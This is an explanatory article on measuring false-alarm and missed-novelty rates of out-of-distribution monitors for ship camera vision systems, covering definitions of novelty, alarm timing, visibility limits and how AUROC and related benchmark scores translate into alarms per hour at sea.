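# Measuring false-alarm and missed-novelty rates of out-of-distribution monitors at sea

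## What a novelty monitor on a ship does

A novelty monitor, also called an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, is a program that scores how much each image from a ship's camera differs from the vision system's training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The ship's object detector finds and names other vessels, buoys and swimmers, and the monitor runs beside it to flag things the detector never learned to find. The monitor can raise a false alarm over ordinary water, or miss a real unknown obstacle as the ship approaches it. Anyone relying on the monitor needs to know how often each happens, but misses are far harder to count than false alarms.

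*Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares cameras with the other sensors that ships carry. The automatic identification system (AIS) gives the name, position and course only of vessels that broadcast them, so it does not show a drifting container. S-band radar reaches far in bad weather but resolves small targets poorly. X-band radar resolves them better but loses signal in rain and snow. Cameras cost little and give fine detail by day, but rain, haze, darkness and glare degrade their images. Detecting a small object with no transmitter therefore depends heavily on the camera and the software that processes its images.

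### What a fixed list of classes leaves out

An object detector takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class name and a confidence score. Internally it proposes many more boxes, often about a thousand, and drops those whose confidence falls below a cut-off. The class names come from a list that the developers settled before training, and training pushes the detector to treat everything off the list as background. This approach rests on the "closed-world assumption", which Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Developers build and test the system as if the data it meets in use will come from the same distribution as the training data.

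Maritime classifiers use short lists of classes, most of them types of boat. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), Becktor, Schöller and colleagues trained a classifier for the GreenHopper, a Danish autonomous vessel, on seven classes: red buoys, green buoys, people and kayaks, commercial vessels, leisure craft, sailboats with the sail up, and sailboats with the sail down. *ABOShips* (2021), a set of images from Finnish waters, has eleven classes. One of them, "miscellaneous", covers unusual floating objects and contains 200 of some 42,000 labelled objects. *A Benchmark for Maritime Object Detection with Centernet on an Improved Dataset* (2023) describes a later revision that merged the eleven classes into four (powerboat, ship, sailboat, stationary object) because the rare classes had too few examples. Neither the Danish list nor the revised Finnish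 one has a class for a floating container, a log or an ice sheet. *A comprehensive review of datasets and deep learning techniques for vision* (2024) sorts the labels in many maritime datasets into 29 kinds of object, most of which are also types of vessel.

When a container drifts into view, the detector either gives it a wrong name from its list of known classes or draws no box around it. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) measured both failures on everyday photographs. Objects that resembled a known class more often got that class's name, while objects unlike any known class more often got no box. If the pattern holds at sea, the detector has a fair chance of labelling a boxy container as a ship and of missing a flat ice sheet or a waterlogged log. A missing box is worse than a wrong name, which may do little harm because a container marked "ship" is still something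 to steer around.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, tested a detector on images of everyday scenes containing 15,704 objects from classes it had never learned. The detector placed a candidate box on 67.3% of these objects and gave every one of those a known-class label; for example, it labelled trucks "car" in 66% of cases. The remaining third had no box that fitted. With only a "not known" label added, the detector found 0.52% of the unknown objects. It rated empty background as even more "not known" than the objects, so background boxes filled the 100 places that it keeps per image. A better way of ranking the boxes raised the figure to 43.5%. There is no reason to expect the same percentages at sea, but the mechanism probably carries over because it comes from how detectors learn.

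Another fix is to drop the class names. *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2022) argues that obstacles at sea vary too much in appearance for category-specific detectors, and describes work that treats everything except water as a single obstacle class. This works well for containers and logs, but it doesn't distinguish a burning dock from an ordinary one, or a buoy carrying a flag for divers below from a plain one.

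A novelty monitor fills part of that gap. It needs no class for the hazard, only a record of what is ordinary, and it responds to whatever departs from that record. However, it gives the crew less information. If it scores whole frames, it neither names nor locates the hazard. Scoring the detector's boxes one by one does provide a position, but any object the detector fails to box gets no score. In one of the benchmark sets that Montoya and colleagues examined, a detector trained on driving scenes returned no boxes for 59% of the images.

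### One monitor, step by step

Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tried a whole-frame monitor on maritime images. They knew of no earlier work on anomalies in images from a vessel's own camera, and adapted a design that Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) made for drones and self-driving cars in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. The monitor is meant to tell an operator on shore when the vessel has left the conditions its designers planned for, as the draft international code for autonomous ships would require.

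The monitor first uses a vision-language model (here OpenAI's GPT-4o), which takes in images and writes text, to describe the frame in one sentence. The model's instructions limit the description to objects and hazards that matter for navigation, and exclude the vessel itself and the people on board.

An embedding model then maps the sentence to a vector, a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of how closely two vectors align is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 when they point the same way and falls as the angle grows.

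Before any of this, the researchers had put 1,000 ordinary scenes through the same two steps and stored the vectors. The anomaly score of a new frame is one minus its highest similarity to any stored scene:

$$s(e_t) = 1 - \max_{i}\,\frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

Here $e_t$ is the vector of the new frame and $e_1,\dots,e_{1000}$ are the stored vectors. The score depends only on the closest stored vector, so a frame that closely matches one of them gets a low score even if it is very different from the other 999.

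The threshold also comes from the ordinary scenes. The researchers scored each of the 1,000 stored scenes against the other 999, a procedure called leave-one-out, because a scene compared with the full store would match itself perfectly and score zero. They set the threshold at the 95% quantile of the resulting 1,000 scores, which is the smallest value with at least 950 scores at or below it. This was 0.2375, so the monitor flags a frame when its best match has a similarity below 0.7625. In an invented example, a frame described as "two sailboats ahead to port" might have a best match at 0.90, score 0.10 and pass, while "a half-submerged container dead ahead" might have a best match at 0.70, score 0.30 and be flagged.

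Christensen and colleagues tested the monitor on 100 further ordinary frames and ten synthetically edited hazard scenes, including a dock on fire, ice sheets and floating containers. The monitor flagged all ten hazards, a recall of 1.00. It also flagged about four of the 100 ordinary frames, a false positive rate of about 0.04. It ran at 0.5 to 1 frame per second, including the time to query a vision-language model in the cloud. The researchers call the test small and present it as a sign that the method works on maritime images at all. In their later runs on the water, they triggered the alert by hand, so the monitor itself has not been tested at sea.

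The 4% false-alarm rate is close to what the method produces by construction, because a threshold at the 95% quantile flags about 5% of ordinary frames when the new frames resemble the stored ones. They did here, since both sets came from *ABOships-PLUS*, the revised Finnish dataset, whose makers took one image every 15 seconds from video shot on a moving waterbus in summer daylight. If the test frames came from the same trips as the stored frames, many may have been taken within a minute or two of a stored one. Fog, winter, night or another coast could push the rate well above 4%, and the researchers leave that measurement to future work.

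The method does not set the recall, which is the share of hazards the monitor catches, because the calibration data included no hazards. Ten scenes are too few to estimate recall precisely. A monitor that misses one hazard in five would still catch ten out of ten about one time in nine.

These ten may also have been easy. The monitor works from the sentence, so an object that the sentence omits cannot raise the score. In a separate experiment, the same researchers asked a range of vision-language models, including GPT-4o, to describe hazards in 40 harbour scenes. Only 1% of the answers on edited-in fires fell into the worst quarter of all answers, compared with 64% of those on real photographs of a diver's flag and 30% of those on real photographs of a person in the water. The models often mistook the flag or the person for a buoy or clutter, or did not mention them. The researchers attribute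 this mainly to how small and rare the objects are, but say that editing may also make a scene easier. A distant log also looks small, so a model may be more likely to misidentify or omit it than the burning dock.

Other monitors also use a threshold but apply it to a different score. Some use the classifier's own confidence and treat a low top probability as a sign of novelty, although Becktor and colleagues point out that these probabilities tend to be too high. Some measure distance in feature space, which is how far the network's internal description of an image lies from its descriptions of the training images. The monitor above is similar but measures distance between sentences. Others use reconstruction error. They train a network to compress and rebuild ordinary images, and treat an image it rebuilds badly as unfamiliar.

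### Four outcomes, three units

Whatever the score, the monitor's thresholded output is yes or no, and a relevant unknown object is either present or absent, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Relevant unknown object present | No such object present |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Correct alarm (true positive) | False alarm (false positive) |
| No alarm | Miss (false negative) | Correct silence (true negative) |

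Lowering the threshold catches more novelties but also raises more false alarms. A monitor that flagged every frame would never miss a novelty, so one error rate alone describes a monitor badly. Hodge and colleagues advise developers to require a specific false positive rate at a specific true positive rate, rather than "a robust OOD detector". It is sometimes hard to tell whether a novelty is relevant, because many unfamiliar things are harmless. Sinha and colleagues use a slower model to decide whether each flagged scene calls for action.

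The table also does not specify whether the user is counting flagged frames, alarms or encounters. A flagged frame is a single image whose score exceeds the threshold. An alarm is one notification to the crew, the operator or the autonomy system, sent after the software has merged flagged frames that are close together in time. An encounter is one passage near one physical object, from the moment the object could first come into view until the ship is past it.

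Suppose a container stays in view for three minutes at one frame per second, and the monitor flags 40 of the 180 frames in a single cluster. Recall per frame is only 22%, but the crew got one alarm, and if it came early enough to turn the ship, the monitor did not miss the container. The figures of 1.00 and 0.04 from Christensen and colleagues are also rates per frame, so a mariner cannot read either as a rate per voyage.

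A hypothetical ship illustrates such conversions. It spends 5,000 hours a year at sea, its monitor scores one frame per second, and it meets one relevant unknown object per 1,000 hours at sea. All three numbers are assumptions. Five thousand hours is a little over half the year, and one frame per second is the upper end of the speed range in the test above. The encounter rate is a guess, and the true rate must differ greatly between a river mouth after a flood and the open ocean. With these numbers, the monitor scores 18 million frames a year and the ship has five encounters.

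Almost all of a novelty monitor's hours at sea are ordinary, so false alarms can be counted within weeks, and each one leaves a time and an image that a person can check. A missed object goes unrecorded unless the ship strikes it or somebody on deck notices it. Even a complete record of the year's five encounters would give a poor estimate of the miss rate, because a monitor that misses one encounter in five on average has a 33% chance of missing none of them.

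## What counts as a novelty, a false alarm and a miss

We must define what the monitor should detect before we can measure either error rate. Suppose a ferry passes a floating log and the monitor raises no alarm. If the monitor should report objects from outside the training classes, this is a miss. If it should report mistakes by the vision system, and another part of that system has already marked the log as an obstacle, it was right not to raise an alarm. On a ship heavy enough to push the log aside, nobody would want an alarm under either definition.

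### Three meanings of "novel"

Discussions of novelty at sea tend to confuse three properties: an object's class may be absent from the training data, the detector may make an error on the object, and the object may matter to the ship. A floating container that the detector fails to detect has all three. A gull belongs to a new class if the detector was not trained on birds, but it doesn't matter to the ship, and failing to detect it is not an error. A yacht that the detector fails to detect in glare is an error that matters to the ship, even though the training data contains many yachts.

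By the usual test, an image shows a new class if its true label is not among the labels the model can output (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*). The result depends on how the developers wrote the list of labels. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (2026) describes a benchmark, LaRS, that sorts moving obstacles into eight classes, including "animal", "float" and "other". Any floating object, such as a container, fits under "other", so by this test none is ever new to a system trained on LaRS. Broad labels cause the same problem, because "commercial vessel" covers a dredger even if the training images never showed one. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) point out in *ImageNet-OOD* that a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, which makes it unclear whether a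 cat is new. It makes more sense to ask whether the training images showed that kind of object.

An object of a known class can still be novel if its state is new. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) counts both new classes and new attributes of known classes as changes in content. On that reading, a ship on fire is novel to a detector trained on thousands of ships, none of them burning.

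An image can also look unfamiliar because of light, weather or a dirty lens, even if it contains nothing new. Researchers call this covariate shift, and a list of labels cannot define where it begins. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. We cannot tell from these results at which step the images stop being ordinary, and the same problem arises at sea, where haze thickens just as gradually.

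Yang and colleagues tested nine methods of scoring novelty on 13 image classifiers and found the modern methods more sensitive to changes in appearance than to new classes. When they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's answer stayed the same, but under two of the methods the image moved nearly 40% down the ranking towards "novel". If maritime monitors behave the same way, a change in the light could set off an alarm more readily than a new object such as a container.

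The crew cares about relevance, which is the hardest of the three properties to define. *MarUCOD* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a military surveillance system that looks for "unknown but concerned" objects, meaning unfamiliar things in the sea area that deserve suspicion. An object detector with a low confidence threshold proposes everything that resembles an object. A segmentation network, which divides the image into regions, then removes whatever lies on coastal land. Finally, a clustering step separates familiar objects from unfamiliar ones.

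Yoon and colleagues say that "concerned" and "unconcerned" objects have no clear definition. Their system filters objects mainly by location, keeping those on the water and discarding those on land. This rule suits a search for suspicious craft, but a ship using it could get alarms for gulls on the water and would probably get none for a burning dock.

A ship needs a rule for relevance tied to its own hull and route. One possible rule counts an object as relevant if a competent officer would change course or speed for it, or report it. Under this rule, a floating log can be relevant to a five-metre passenger ferry but not to a tanker, so two ships with identical monitors on identical routes can have different miss rates.

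### Judging a monitor by the system's errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that novelty is the wrong standard for a safety monitor. What a safety engineer wants, they say, is to stop wrong outputs before they do harm, and novelty is only a stand-in for that. They write $f(x)$ for the model's answer on an input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ for the true answer, and define the model's scope as the inputs it gets right:

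$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect monitor flags every input outside $D_f$ and no input inside it. A novelty detector flags unfamiliar inputs instead, so it discards good answers when the model handles those inputs well, as models often do, and it misses failures on familiar inputs.

To see how much this matters, they simulated a perfect novelty detector, using the known labels to flag every novel image and no ordinary one, and measured the share of the classifier's errors it caught. Across 18 experiments with new classes, it missed a median of more than 7% of the errors. The results were worse for changes in appearance and for images altered to fool the classifier. The choice of standard also changed which of six real monitors looked best. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no such lead when the monitors were scored on novelty. *Can we Defend Against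 the Unknown?* (2024) also adopts the error standard, partly because it doesn't require defining what is out of distribution.

The argument is stronger at sea than the 7% suggests. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 6.3% of ordinary images, as one of theirs was before any brightening. A perfect novelty detector would catch 94% of all errors if half of the test images were novel, but less than 2% if one in 1,000 were, because nearly all the errors would then be on ordinary images. On the hypothetical ship with five encounters a year, at three minutes each, only one frame in 20,000 would be novel. A novelty monitor therefore does not protect against the detector's mistakes on ordinary images.

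The same arithmetic is also a reason not to use the error standard alone. If ordinary mistakes make up more than 98% of the errors, a monitor can score well on errors and still miss every container. To measure how well it detects unknown obstacles, evaluators have to count them separately.

The error standard needs a further rule when the model is a detector. Guérin and colleagues mostly discuss classifiers, which must label every image and so are always wrong on a new class. A detector can return no box for a container, and if containers aren't on its label list, that output counts as correct. Evaluators must therefore count an error whenever the detector fails to find something the ship must avoid.

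An evaluation also has to specify how much detector error makes an image count as wrong. Dario and colleagues, who tested monitors on a runway detector for aircraft, count the whole image as an error if the detector misses a runway or draws a box where there is none. That works when each image contains one runway. In a marina with 50 moored boats, the detector may miss at least one in almost every frame, so a monitor that flagged every frame would score very well.

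The main objection to Guérin and colleagues is that a count based on one model's errors does not apply to the next model. They say themselves that a network with a different architecture or different weights has a different scope, and so a different ideal monitor. For example, the current detector may box a container by luck and miss it after the next update. They would presumably run the new model on the old labelled images and count again, which is easy if the ship kept the footage but impossible if it kept only the frames on which the old model failed. Yang and colleagues note that the new-class standard does not depend on the model, and consider it still useful for systems that keep learning after deployment.

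*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that monitors based on a classifier's confidence measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign. Such a monitor can therefore miss a container that the classifier confidently labels a ship.

The practical approach to unknown obstacles is to count encounters with objects that are both new (in class or state) and relevant, and to record whether the rest of the vision system handled each one. The count stays valid if the detector changes, and the records give the error-based figure for the current detector.

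### Which alarms are false

*Ships and marine technology* (2018), a specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers systems that detect people falling from ships. It defines a false alarm as a "system activation not caused by an actual MOB event", where an MOB (man overboard) event is a person going over the side and into the water, by accident or on purpose. The full standard that replaced it, ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (2020), keeps the definition and adds a requirement that an operator review every alarm, decide whether it was real, and record the cause of each false one.

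This works because whether somebody is in the water does not depend on the sensor, and the crew can find out by checking the video or counting heads. If a gull or a deck chair set off the alarm, the alarm was false, however much the object looked like a person.

The definition stops being useful if "novelty" replaces "MOB event", because hardly any alarm would then be false. An alarm over a rare seabird, for example, would be caused by an actual novelty, since the bird really is unlike the training data. If "hazard" replaces "MOB event" instead, the same alarm is false, and so is an alarm over a strange-looking barge that the detector had already boxed correctly.

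Alarms raised when no relevant unknown object is present come from three kinds of scene. The first contains nothing but glare or a drop of water on the lens. The second contains something real but harmless, such as birds or a wake. The third contains something unfamiliar that the vision system has handled correctly, such as an unusual vessel with the right label. In an invented example, a monitor raises 30 alarms in 100 hours: 12 over glare or water on the lens, 9 over birds and wakes, 7 over correctly labelled unusual vessels, and 2 over relevant unknown objects.

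| Alarms that count as false | Number | Per hour | Share of alarms that count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing there | 12 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Nothing there, or harmless | 21 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Nothing there, harmless, or already handled | 28 | 0.28 | 7% |

The false-alarm rate more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, and the share of correct alarms falls from 60% to 7%, even though the monitor is the same. The bottom row is probably the better basis for planning a crew's workload, because every alarm takes somebody's attention whatever its cause. The separate counts are more useful to a developer, since a dirty lens and a flock of gulls need different remedies. Logging the cause of each alarm, as ISO requires, lets anyone apply their own definition later.

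FAA's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), the US aviation regulator's guidance on cockpit alerts, uses "false alert" only for an alert caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. A "nuisance alert" comes from a system that is working as designed but is unnecessary in the circumstances. A novelty monitor is designed to flag the unfamiliar, so its alarms over gulls and odd barges are all nuisance alerts under these terms. A supplier could therefore truthfully report almost no false alerts for a monitor with so many unnecessary alarms that the crew has switched it off.

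### When an alarm comes too late

An alarm that leaves no time to turn or stop is a miss, even though the monitor detected the object. The distance at which an object must become visible is

$$D = v\,(t_m + t_r) + d$$

where $v$ is the ship's speed, $t_m$ the time the monitor takes to raise the alarm, $t_r$ the time until somebody or something acts on it, and $d$ the distance the ship then needs to stop. If the ship can turn clear in less distance than it takes to stop, that distance replaces $d$.

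Christensen and colleagues collect some evidence on $t_r$. Experiments on highly automated inland vessels suggest that a human needs more than 20 seconds to take control, even in simplified scenarios. Survey results for merchant ships suggest that the response takes minutes, including the time to reach the controls. At 15 knots, a ship covers almost 1,400 metres in three minutes.

Suppose a ferry travels at 10 knots, or 5.14 metres per second, and needs 60 metres to stop. A drifting container becomes visible on camera at 80 metres. The monitor takes 2 seconds to raise the alarm and a remote operator takes 20 seconds to respond, so the required distance is 5.14 × 22 + 60, or about 173 metres. The encounter counts as a miss because the ferry reaches the container after about 16 seconds, before the operator has control.

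If the ferry's autonomy system instead starts to stop the vessel 1 second after the alarm, the required distance falls to about 75 metres, and the ferry stops with 5 metres to spare. If the ferry is moving at 2 knots and can stop in 5 metres, even the remote operator needs only 28 metres. The same monitor can therefore succeed or fail on the same container depending on the ship's speed and who responds, so a miss rate means little unless it is reported with the speed and the response time.

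Maritime benchmarks include distance but usually don't apply this condition. Bovcon, Muhovič and colleagues (2021) recorded the *MODS* test images from a small uncrewed boat with a top speed of 2.5 metres per second. *eWaSR* (2023), which tests an obstacle detector on those images, gives separate results for a "danger zone" within 15 metres of the boat. At top speed, the boat crosses that zone in 6 seconds. If the detector first finds an obstacle at 10 metres, it scores a detection in that frame, but a remote operator has only 4 seconds to respond at top speed.

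A timely alarm must also be about the right object. Suppose false alarms occur at random, averaging six an hour. The chance of at least one during a three-minute encounter with a container is then 26%, so a monitor that never responds to containers would seem to detect about a quarter of them. This risk is particularly high with whole-frame monitors, although the one that Christensen and colleagues tested outputs a sentence, which a reviewer can check for a mention of the container.

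### Objects the camera barely shows

Some hazards are too small in a camera image to be seen until it is too late, and a fully submerged log does not appear at any distance. With a camera 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, the visible part of a waterlogged container that stands half a metre above the surface would be about 10 pixels high at 80 metres, 5 at the 173 metres that the ferry needs, and 2 at 400 metres. *Tiny Obstacle Discovery by Occlusion-Aware Multilayer Regression* (2021) mentions a similarly small obstacle in research data, measuring 7 by 8 pixels in an image of 1,278 by 958.

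One answer is to leave such objects out of the count. *Fast image-based obstacle detection from unmanned surface vehicles* (2015) did something similar by marking a band below the water's edge in each image where small obstacles did not count. This avoids penalizing the software for missing what the camera does not record, but it misleads the crew, because the ship can still hit a log that was left out of the count.

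Reporting two miss rates is better than reporting one. The ship's rate covers every relevant unknown object the ship passed, visible or not, and measures for the owner how much protection the camera and monitor provide together. The monitor's rate covers only objects that a person who knows where to look can find in the recorded images while there is still time to act. With a remote operator in charge, the container at 80 metres counts in the ship's rate but not in the monitor's, because no software could have raised the alarm early enough.

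Evaluators should fix the visibility rule before looking at the monitor's output, so that they can't excuse a miss afterwards by deciding the object was not visible. The rule could set a minimum size in pixels. The man-overboard standard sets physical limits: a person taller than 1.466 metres, waves up to 2.5 metres, no rain or snow, and a ship speed of up to 25 knots. ISO warns that performance may get worse outside these conditions and that nobody can yet say by how much. Limits like these are the basis for trials with dummies and for choosing the objects in a test set.

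### Six cases

The table applies to a small ferry with a detector trained to recognize vessels, buoys and people. An alarm is correct if the object or its state is absent from the training data and relevant to the ship.

| Case | Absent from training? | Does the vision system err? | Does it matter to the ship? | An alarm is | Silence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning ship of a known class | The class no, the fire yes | Not in the label, but it overlooks the fire | Yes | Correct | A miss |
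| Flock of birds | Yes, unless the list includes animals | No, if it ignores them | No | False (harmless) | Correct |
| Drifting container seen at 80 m | Yes | Yes, if it draws no box | Yes | Correct if in time, otherwise a miss | A miss |
| Unusual vessel labelled "boat" | No, the class is known | No | Yes, as any boat does | False (already handled) | Correct |
| Log that water segmentation marks as an obstacle | Yes | The detector does, the whole system does not | Yes | Correct but redundant | A miss without consequences |
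| Fog | No new object | Often | Yes, as a condition | A separate category | No encounter, so no miss |

The burning ship shows that a correct label can be a poor excuse for missing a novelty. The label "ship" is accurate, and a collision-avoidance system would give the vessel the usual clearance. Christensen and colleagues argue that such systems work from geometry, while the right response to a fire depends on what the scene means. A strict new-class definition would exclude this case, as well as a familiar buoy carrying a diver's flag.

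Whether the log counts as a miss depends on what "the vision system" includes. Bovcon and colleagues note that segmentation can mark debris that the detector never learned. If the ship steers by the segmentation output, it will avoid the log whether or not the monitor reacts. Under Guérin and colleagues' standard, the monitor would then be correct to stay silent, and an alarm would be false. The table records a miss because the next version of the segmentation network might fail to mark the log, but evaluators should count such misses separately from those that left the ship with no warning.

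Fog fits the scheme worst, because it is not an object and the ship does not pass it. Dario and colleagues treat it as a question of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the designers intend a system to work. Their runway detector's domain requires clear daylight without fog, and they recommend a separate monitor for such conditions, often with extra sensors. In their experiment, that monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude, because the dataset recorded no weather. It therefore could not detect the artificial fog they added to the images, which left detection to the monitors that used the image or the detector's internal signals.

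*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines an out-of-distribution input as one to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". By this definition, whether a fog alarm is correct depends partly on the conditions the designers chose to cover. If they excluded fog, the alarm is correct and useful to the operator. If they approved the ship for fog and the detector still works, it is a false alarm. A bank of fog can also keep a monitor above its threshold for hours, which might count as one alarm or hundreds, depending on how the software merges flagged frames. The simplest remedy is to log the hours of fog and their alarms separately, and to calculate the ordinary false-alarm rate from the remaining hours.

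## What AUROC and other benchmark scores measure

Most papers on novelty monitors report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, often with a second figure called FPR95. They rarely report false alarms per hour or missed encounters. AUROC and FPR95 both come from a test in which the monitor scores one set of ordinary images and one set of novel images. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, reviewed the metrics in use and found that every paper they examined reported AUROC. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.98 may still miss nine novel frames in ten on a ship that tolerates very few false alarms, so the score does not mean that the monitor is right 98% of the time.

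### The ROC curve and the area under it

Lowering the threshold raises both the false positive rate and the recall, counted here per frame. The ROC curve plots recall against false positive rate for every possible threshold, from the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. The area under this curve is the AUROC. A monitor that guesses at random follows the diagonal and has an AUROC of 0.5. If every novel frame scores higher than every ordinary one, the AUROC is 1.

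The area is also a probability, as a tiny test set shows. Suppose three novel frames score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four ordinary frames score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. As the threshold comes down, the curve moves a quarter of the plot's width to the right each time the threshold passes an ordinary frame. Its height at that moment is the share of novel frames that scored higher than that ordinary frame. The four heights are 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, so the area is their mean, 0.75. Counting pairs gives the same answer, because the novel frame has the higher score in 9 of the 12 possible pairs. For $N_n$ novel frames and $N_o$ ordinary ones,

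$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_n N_o}\sum_{i=1}^{N_n}\sum_{j=1}^{N_o}\mathbf{1}\left[s(n_i) > s(o_j)\right]$$

where $s$ is the anomaly score, the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, and ties count as half. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) uses this pair count, and *SG-OIF* (2025) gives the integral and the probability side by side. AUROC is therefore the chance that a random novel frame scores above a random ordinary one.

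AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold. It also stays the same when novel frames become rarer, provided they are the same kind of frames. But it gives every false positive rate equal weight, and half of the ROC plot's width covers rates above 50%, at which the monitor would flag most of an ordinary voyage.

### FPR95, precision-recall area and partial AUROC

FPR95 describes a single point on the curve. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) defines it as the chance that an ordinary example raises a false alarm when the monitor detects 95% of the anomalous ones. In the tiny test set, the monitor must catch all three novel frames to reach 95%. That requires a threshold below 0.3, which also flags two of the four ordinary frames, so FPR95 is 50%. If the testers drop the hardest novel frame, FPR95 falls to 25%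 even though the monitor has not changed.

Other papers use the name FPR95 for a different quantity. They set the threshold so that 95% of the ordinary examples pass, and report the share of novel examples that also pass, which is a miss rate. Becktor et al. and Humblot-Renaux et al. both found papers that switch between the two versions without saying so. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, names novel images as the positive class but sets the FPR95 threshold on the ordinary ones.

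The precision-recall curve plots precision, here the share of flagged frames that are novel, against recall. The area under it is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. In the tiny test set, precision is 1 when the threshold reaches the first novel frame, 2/3 at the second and 3/5 at the third, for an area of about 0.76. If ordinary frames become ten times as common, with ten copies of each, AUROC and FPR95 do not move, but the precision-recall area drops to 0.43. The share of novel frames, $\pi$, enters the formula directly:

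$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

where $R$ is the recall and $F$ the false positive rate.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend this area for rare anomalies because it takes their frequency into account. *What Information Matters?* (2026) also prefers it in such cases and warns that AUROC can look too optimistic. This helps only if novel examples are as rare in the test as they are in use. Hendrycks and colleagues tested with one novel example for every five ordinary ones, but for the hypothetical ship with five encounters a year, only about one frame in 20,000 is novel. The area also depends on which class is treated as positive. For one ship classifier, Becktor and colleagues got an area of 96% with ordinary images as the positive class and 55% with novel ones.

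Partial AUROC uses only the left part of the ROC curve, up to a maximum false positive rate $p$. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (2026), which gives the rules and results of a contest in detecting faulty machines by their sound, sets $p$ at 0.1 and combines partial AUROC with the full AUROC in the official score. Each pair then consists of a novel example and one of the highest-scoring tenth of the ordinary examples. With $p$ at 0.25, the only ordinary frame that counts in the tiny test set is the one that scored 0.7, and the partial AUROC is 1/3. Guessing scores $p/2$ on this scale, or 0.05 in the contest, unless the figure is rescaled.

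*Sub-Band Spectral Matching with Localized Score Aggregation for Robust Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) says that partial AUROC up to a false positive rate of $p = 0.1$ emphasizes performance under strict false-alarm limits. That limit is not strict for a ship, where a false positive rate of 0.1 at one frame per second means 360 flagged frames an hour. Evaluators could choose a much smaller $p$, but they would need far more data. If $p$ corresponds to one flagged frame a day, the test set must contain at least 86,400 ordinary frames for the limit to allow even one false positive.

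| Measure | Threshold | Share of novel examples | Choice of novel examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Averages over all | No effect | Matters |
| FPR95 | The one that catches 95% of the novel test examples | No effect | Matters, especially the lowest-scoring ones |
| Precision-recall area | Averages over all levels of recall | Large effect | Matters |
| Partial AUROC | Averages over those with false positive rates up to $p$ | No effect | Matters |

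### An AUROC of 0.98 on a ship

To turn an AUROC into error rates, we have to assume something about the shape of the scores. The simplest assumption is that ordinary and novel scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Put the ordinary mean at 0, the novel mean at $d$ and both standard deviations at 1. The difference between a random novel score and a random ordinary one is then normal with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

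$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For an AUROC of 0.98, $d/\sqrt{2}$ must be 2.054, so $d$ is 2.90. The two means lie 2.90 standard deviations apart.

To catch 95% of novel frames, the threshold must lie 1.645 standard deviations below their mean, at 2.90 − 1.645 = 1.26. About 10.4% of ordinary frames score higher than that. At one frame per second, the monitor flags about 374 ordinary frames an hour, or 9,000 a day.

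Suppose instead that the operator accepts one flagged ordinary frame per day. With 86,400 frames in a day, the false positive rate must be 1/86,400, or about 0.0000116. This puts the threshold at 4.23, which is 1.33 standard deviations above the novel mean. Only 9.2% of novel frames score that high. Allowing one flagged ordinary frame per hour raises recall to 29%.

| AUROC | Separation $d$ | Ordinary frames flagged when catching 95% of novel ones | Recall per frame at one flagged ordinary frame a day |
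|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 43% | 0.8% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 25% | 2.8% |
| 0.98 | 2.90 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 5% | 17% |
| 0.999 | 4.37 | 0.3% | 55% |

To catch 95% of novel frames while flagging one ordinary frame a day, a monitor needs a separation of 5.88 and an AUROC of 0.99998. That AUROC would appear as 100.00 in a paper that reports it as a percentage with two decimals.

Even when AUROC is high, many ordinary frames can score higher than a novel one. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) restates AUROC as one minus the average rank of novel objects among ordinary ones. At an AUROC of 0.98, an average of 2% of ordinary frames score higher than a novel frame, which is 72 frames an hour at one frame per second.

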